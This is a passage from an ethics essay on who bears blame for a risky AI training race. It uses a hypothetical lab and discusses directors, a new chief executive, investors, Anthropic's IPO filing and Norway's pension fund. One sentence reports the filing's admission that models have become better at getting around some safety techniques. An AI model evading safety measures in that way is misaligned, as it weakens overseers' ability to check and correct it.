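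Directors whom the Trust chooses are also less able than most to plead commercial pressure. Ordinary shareholders cannot simply vote them out, though a large enough majority can change the Trust's powers. Because the arrangement exists so that somebody on the board can disappoint investors, a director who takes such a seat has a weak excuse if she says that investors left her no choice.

### Outvoted

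A director who keeps losing votes against dangerous runs may have a good reason to stay. Suppose each of Thornbury's other six directors has an 80 per cent chance of voting for a run like this one, independently of the others. They would split three against three about 8 per cent of the time, and her vote would then decide the matter. Over four such votes, she would have about a 29 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote at least once. Real directors influence one another, so the figure could be much lower on a united board, or higher if she is persuasive. But one vote in seven can easily be worth keeping, especially if management would replace her with someone more obliging.

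This answer gets weaker the longer she stays. Once she has lost several votes for the same reason, she knows how her colleagues vote, and another year of dissent may achieve little except to let Thornbury list a health regulator among its directors. She is also helping to sell a decision she believes is wrong if she votes against the run in private and then assures the public that the board examined it thoroughly.

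Treating old findings as settled is an easier fault to overlook. If the board resolved in March that rivals were close, and a new chief executive joined in July, nobody can blame her for the resolution. But if she relies on it in September without asking whether it is still true, she has adopted it.

### The chief executive and the director at Thornbury

The new chief executive arrives when the dangerous run is about to start, and we assume, as before, that starting it would be wrong. He is not to blame for what happened in 2021, and he deserves time to deal with the contracts and promises the founders left him, but he can postpone the run immediately.

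If the new chief executive lets the run start in his third week, over the safety staff's objections, that is his decision. He knew when he accepted the job that Thornbury was racing, and he could have made postponing the run a condition of taking it. The risk of being dismissed does not excuse him either, since losing a well-paid job is not much of a threat to a man who has just left another one. If the directors dismiss him for postponing the run and then order it themselves, the blame is theirs. If he starts the run, he is as much to blame for it as a founder who had stayed on and started it would be, though the founder would also have to answer for 2021.

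He might still defend the run as the lesser evil. That defence depends on whether the rivals would do something worse, and his being new makes no difference to it. To show that they would, he would need better evidence than the company's repeated claims.

If he postpones the run, he has done most of what anyone could fairly ask of him in his first month. By about the sixth month, he should have decided how fast Thornbury ought to go and proposed that pace to the board. If he presents a first annual budget designed to keep the company in front, he has chosen to continue the race and can no longer describe its pressure as something the founders imposed on him.

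The outside director gets more time and less blame, because she has one vote and learns most of what she knows from management. But as a career health regulator, she would never have accepted a sales department's word that a drug company's trials were adequate. At her first meeting she should ask to hear from the safety staff without their managers in the room. If she votes for the run because the slides looked reassuring, without having asked, she is at fault for not asking. If she asks, votes against the run and loses, she is not at fault for it and can reasonably stay for the next few votes.

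## What do investors take on with their shares?

A director who votes to start a dangerous training run may say that investors would have punished a delay. Thornbury's pension fund is one of those investors. It writes no code and approves no releases, but the director is partly afraid of how shareholders like this fund would react.

Much of the competitive pressure that labs cite as an excuse for racing comes through investors, who desert a company that falls behind. Investors sometimes put their demands in writing. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, its investors reportedly secured the right to take their money back if it did not become a for-profit company within two years.

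In duress law, a person who makes a threat cannot use it as his own defence. Hasan said that Frank Sullivan forced him into a burglary, but Sullivan could not have excused his own part by pointing to Hasan's fear. An investor who tells Thornbury to keep its lead is making a lawful and far milder demand than Sullivan's, but he likewise cannot plead that the race left Thornbury no choice, because he helped to apply that pressure.

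Few investors apply much pressure alone, and fund managers are under some pressure themselves. A manager who avoids AI shares while they double will probably lose clients. This may explain why she buys them, but it is a poor excuse, because she risks only her fees or her job.

She could still offer a justification, but she would have to argue that the racing is right, not just that she had to join in.

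### Four kinds of investor

An early backer funds a lab's entry into the AI race. A strategic investor is a large company that also does business with the lab, usually by selling it computing power. A share buyer invests in a later funding round or a public offering. An index saver owns part of a fund that automatically buys every company on a list.

| | Causal contribution | Knowledge | Control | Ease of exit |
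|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early backer | May make the lab possible | Hears the founders' plans, but cannot know how they will turn out | Often considerable at first, less after each new round | Hard until the company is sold or listed |
| Strategic investor | Supplies capital and computing on a huge scale | Usually extensive | Few votes, but strong contracts | Slow |
| Share buyer | Real in an offering, slight when buying from another shareholder | Whatever the company has published | Usually a small vote | Easy once the shares trade |
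| Index saver | Tiny | May not know that she owns the shares | None, because the fund manager votes | Easy, but she has to leave the whole fund |

Early backers hardly count as later joiners. The founders told Thornbury's first backers that the company would make its rivals hurry, and the backers funded it anyway. If that was wrong, they took part in it, and a critic can blame them without claiming that they inherited any fault. A backer who was told only about medical research has a better defence against that blame.

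Amazon and Google, both strategic investors in Anthropic, each held more than $100 billion of its shares at the price of its November 2026 public offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Strategic partners mostly hold a class of share that normally carries no vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

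Amazon and Google's influence over Anthropic comes from contracts instead. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts $110 billion that Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon for computing and $114.5 billion for Google. It describes such deals as non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the computing. A lab with bills like these can't easily spend six months on safety tests without income from a new model. But a supplier could agree to wait for its money, which an ordinary shareholder can't offer. If Google refused and then said that competition had forced Anthropic to hurry, Google's own contract would have been part of the pressure. Google also builds rival models, so it helps set the pace that Anthropic says it can't slow down alone.

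A nurse whose pension follows the American stock market may know nothing about any of this. She may still own a little of xAI without having chosen to, because xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, a list of large companies that many funds copy, after only 15 trading days. It would be unreasonable to expect the nurse to study every company in her pension, so she is close to blameless. Her fund manager is easier to blame, because he votes her shares together with everyone else's.

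### New capital and existing shares

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto business invested $500 million in Anthropic, largely with its customers' money. Anthropic could spend the investment on researchers and computing. The crypto business then collapsed, and in 2024 its administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying the customers and not to Anthropic. Nobody thinks the buyers took on Bankman-Fried's fraud along with the shares.

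Anthropic's public offering mostly raised new capital. Anthropic sold most of the 1.127 billion shares itself, at $83 each, and existing shareholders sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026). About $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion that buyers paid, or 98 per cent, went to Anthropic, according to the Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Anthropic'ten ilk halka arzda 1 milyar 127 milyon hisse satışı* (2026). The next day the shares opened on the stock exchange at $111.50, and anyone who bought them there paid another shareholder.

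Those later buyers still help Anthropic a little by supporting its share price. To raise another $10 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 120 million shares at $83 each, or about 103 million at $97.17, the first day's closing price. But one buyer hardly moves the price. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimate that ethical investors have barely changed the cost of capital for the companies they avoid.

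It is also unclear how much difference the new capital makes. Anthropic already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal, and only $69.8 billion of its spending commitments fall due within a year. Its commitments total about $895 billion, however, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Buyers in the offering were therefore helping the company meet expansion commitments it could not yet afford, rather than keeping it in business.

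### What Anthropic told its buyers

Investors can plead ignorance only of what they could not reasonably have found out. OpenAI told its early investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after human-level AI arrived, but that warning was about their returns. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares, so it has not yet had to give the public a full account of its risks.

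Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing describes risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also admits that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended may decline.

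Several of the warnings are about racing in particular:

- Anthropic's models could develop so quickly that it cannot put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.
- Its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that do not adopt them, as Yeni Şafak reports. More than 80 per cent of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old.
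- Its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing still plays down the danger and reads it as confirming that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

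Amodei gave buyers a different impression on the day the shares began trading, when he promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. He said that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A buyer who believed him had some reason to think her money would not speed up a reckless launch. She also has no right to complain if Anthropic delays a model and the shares fall.

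Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so investors get used to skimming them. Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares for members of the public, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Few of them can have read the 335-page prospectus, but newspapers and broadcasters reported its main warnings within days. A large fund with its own analysts certainly cannot claim it was not warned. A prospectus is also addressed only to people who might buy, so describing a risk there does not mean that people who never owned a share have accepted it.

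### Why limited liability does not settle the matter

Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but the company's creditors cannot take their other assets. This rule, called limited liability, lets people invest in businesses they cannot supervise. Hardly anyone would buy an index fund if the debts of any company in it could bankrupt them.

Limited liability determines who pays, not who is to blame, and legislators have varied it. Until the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. In 1991 the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay, in proportion to their holdings, for injuries to outsiders that the company cannot cover.

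Limited liability can even give shareholders a reason to favour a launch that is bad for everyone else. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion is considering a hurried release. It has a 90 per cent chance of adding $300 billion to the lab's value and a 10 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The shareholders can lose only their $1 trillion. In billions of dollars, the average results are:

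- for the shareholders, 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 1,000 = +170;
- for everyone, including the shareholders, 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −730.

The launch is a good bet for shareholders only because other people would bear nine-tenths of the damage. Insurance might not help, since Anthropic warns in its filing that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe on this scale. A shareholder who supports such a launch cannot defend himself by citing the legal cap on his losses, because the cap is what makes the bet attractive.

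When Thornbury does have to pay for something, whoever owns the shares at the time bears the loss. Someone who bought last week loses as much per share as someone who has held them since 2021. The recent buyer has inherited a cost without inheriting any blame, as Carla did with her taxes.

### How Norway's fund draws the line

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil and gas revenue and owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. Ethical guidelines have governed it since 2004. A Council on Ethics investigates companies and recommends which to exclude. The central bank, which manages the fund, makes the final decision.

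The fund excludes some companies for what they make, such as tobacco or nuclear weapons, and others for their conduct. It may exclude a company for its conduct if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the company contributes to human rights abuses, severe environmental damage or other grave violations of basic ethical norms. The central bank considers how likely future violations are, how serious they would be, and whether the company is doing what it reasonably can to prevent them. Past wrongs count mainly as evidence of what the company will do next. The fund excludes companies to avoid contributing to wrongdoing, and it leaves punishment to the courts.

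The fund excluded the mining company Rio Tinto in 2008 because of its stake in Grasberg, an Indonesian mine that was dumping huge amounts of waste into a river. Rio Tinto sold the stake in 2018, and the fund made the company eligible again in 2019. The river was still polluted, but Rio Tinto was no longer adding to the pollution. If shareholders inherited a company's past faults, the fund should have kept excluding Rio Tinto.

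By this standard, Thornbury's founding in 2021 would not be enough to exclude it. Its plan to train a model that its own safety staff consider dangerous would matter much more. But the Norwegian guidelines do not mention AI races, so the Council would have to treat the plan as a grave violation of basic norms. It might hesitate to do that while governments allow such plans.

The fund has also tried to influence companies without selling its shares. In 2023 it published its expectations for responsible AI, including board oversight. In 2024 it backed a proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI. The proposal failed, with about 37 per cent of the vote in favour.

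In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions from the country's sovereign wealth fund while a committee reviewed the guidelines. After controversy over business connected with Israel, the government feared that the existing rules could force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies. A fund that owns the whole market can reasonably worry about dropping its biggest companies. But the episode also suggests that investors are least likely to stick to their ethical rules when doing so would cost them the most, and several of those companies are leading the AI race.

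### Can an investor steer a lab, or keep worse owners out?

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has spent years warning about AI and has also invested in it. He was an early investor in DeepMind and joined its board. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. In 2023 he told the news site Semafor that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that creating another AI developer also contributed to proliferation. He was not sure that anyone should be doing such dangerous work. That year he also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

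Tallinn was unusually frank, and a backer who thinks a new lab will be safer than its rivals can reasonably support it while wishing no such labs existed. But an early backer cannot undo his contribution. By the time Tallinn said he had doubts, Anthropic had found much richer investors. After OpenAI's board failed to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, Tallinn said the world should not rely on voluntary governance schemes working as intended.

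Elon Musk had a similar experience. He said on CNBC in 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI rather than to make a return. His stake let him do that, but not stop Google from buying the company that year. He then helped found OpenAI, and later xAI, as competitors.

The best evidence that small shareholders can influence a company's direction comes from other industries. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm that owned about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil, persuaded other shareholders to elect three directors who wanted the oil company to take climate change more seriously. Larger funds supplied nearly all the votes. Even so, ExxonMobil later bought a rival oil producer for about $60 billion.

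At Anthropic such a campaign would be nearly hopeless, because the seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the ordinary vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the directors. But if the founders cannot agree among themselves, the other shareholders would decide, because the special share then votes in proportion to everyone else's, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The Los Angeles Times columnist therefore slightly overstates the case in writing that public shareholders could do "Nothing" if management failed.

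Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that outside shareholders can also go to court to enforce the Trust's terms, but only if they hold at least 10 per cent of certain voting shares for a year. At the offering price, a stake that size would cost tens of billions of dollars. Sharma also writes that if the main reason for going ahead is that other developers pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the decision, but shareholders have no part in it.

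Anthropic designed this structure to insulate itself from investors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and it limits the influence of careful shareholders as well as careless ones. This weakens both investors' claim that they steer the company and the company's claim that investors leave it no choice. Investors can still refuse to supply more money, which matters a great deal to a company with such high costs.

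The other half of the defence, that a careful investor at least takes the place of a worse one, may hold for a small private round, where founders choose a few backers and turn others away. But founders who need enough money stop being selective. In 2025 Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf states, according to *Wired*. He said it was hard to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success", and he used the race excuse, that without such capital it would be much harder to stay at the frontier.

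The claim is even weaker in a public offering. Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares. Demand was strong, so it raised the price and sold 980 million, and then another 147 million through its banks. A careful fund that ordered shares added to the demand that led Anthropic to issue more, rather than taking shares away from a careless fund.

### The pension fund at Thornbury

The pension fund is not to blame for Thornbury's founding, but when it bought the shares it knew that the company was racing, so it has to defend the purchase.

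A pension fund can't say that the law required it to buy the shares. In England, for example, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded in 2014 that pension trustees may take ethical concerns into account if they have good reason to think that members share the concern and the decision does not risk significant financial harm. Avoiding one company would rarely cause such harm to a fund that holds shares in hundreds.

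The members' financial interests may even favour caution. Suppose the fund has $1 billion in Thornbury and $99 billion in the rest of the economy. If Thornbury wins the race and its shares double, the fund gains $1 billion. If Thornbury causes an accident that cuts the value of the fund's other holdings by 5 per cent, the fund loses almost $5 billion. The fund's trustees have no reason to want a reckless launch, and they should tell Thornbury so.

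How much the fund was at fault for buying depends on where its money went. If it bought from another shareholder, Thornbury received nothing and the fault is slight. If it bought new shares in a round that Thornbury held to pay for the dangerous run, it helped finance the run. In that case buying the shares is a serious fault if the run is wrong, even though the fund could not have stopped it. Saying that somebody else would have bought the shares is a weak defence, for the same reasons that it is weak for an engineer to say somebody else would have taken her job.

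Before the run starts, the fund should ask the board who can delay it and what a 90-day delay would cost, a calculation Sharma recommends boards make before every launch. The fund should then say in writing that it would accept that cost. One letter from a shareholder with less than one per cent will not stop the run, but it would give the outside director something to show colleagues who claim that investors will not tolerate a delay.

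If the board goes ahead anyway, the fund can reasonably keep its shares until the next annual meeting and vote against the directors who approved the run. It should buy no new shares in the meantime, and it should sell after the meeting if nothing has changed. A fund that does this is less to blame than the engineer who stays to finish the training code. If it instead presses Thornbury to release the model before the end of the quarter, it is more to blame than she is, and it cannot use the race as an excuse.
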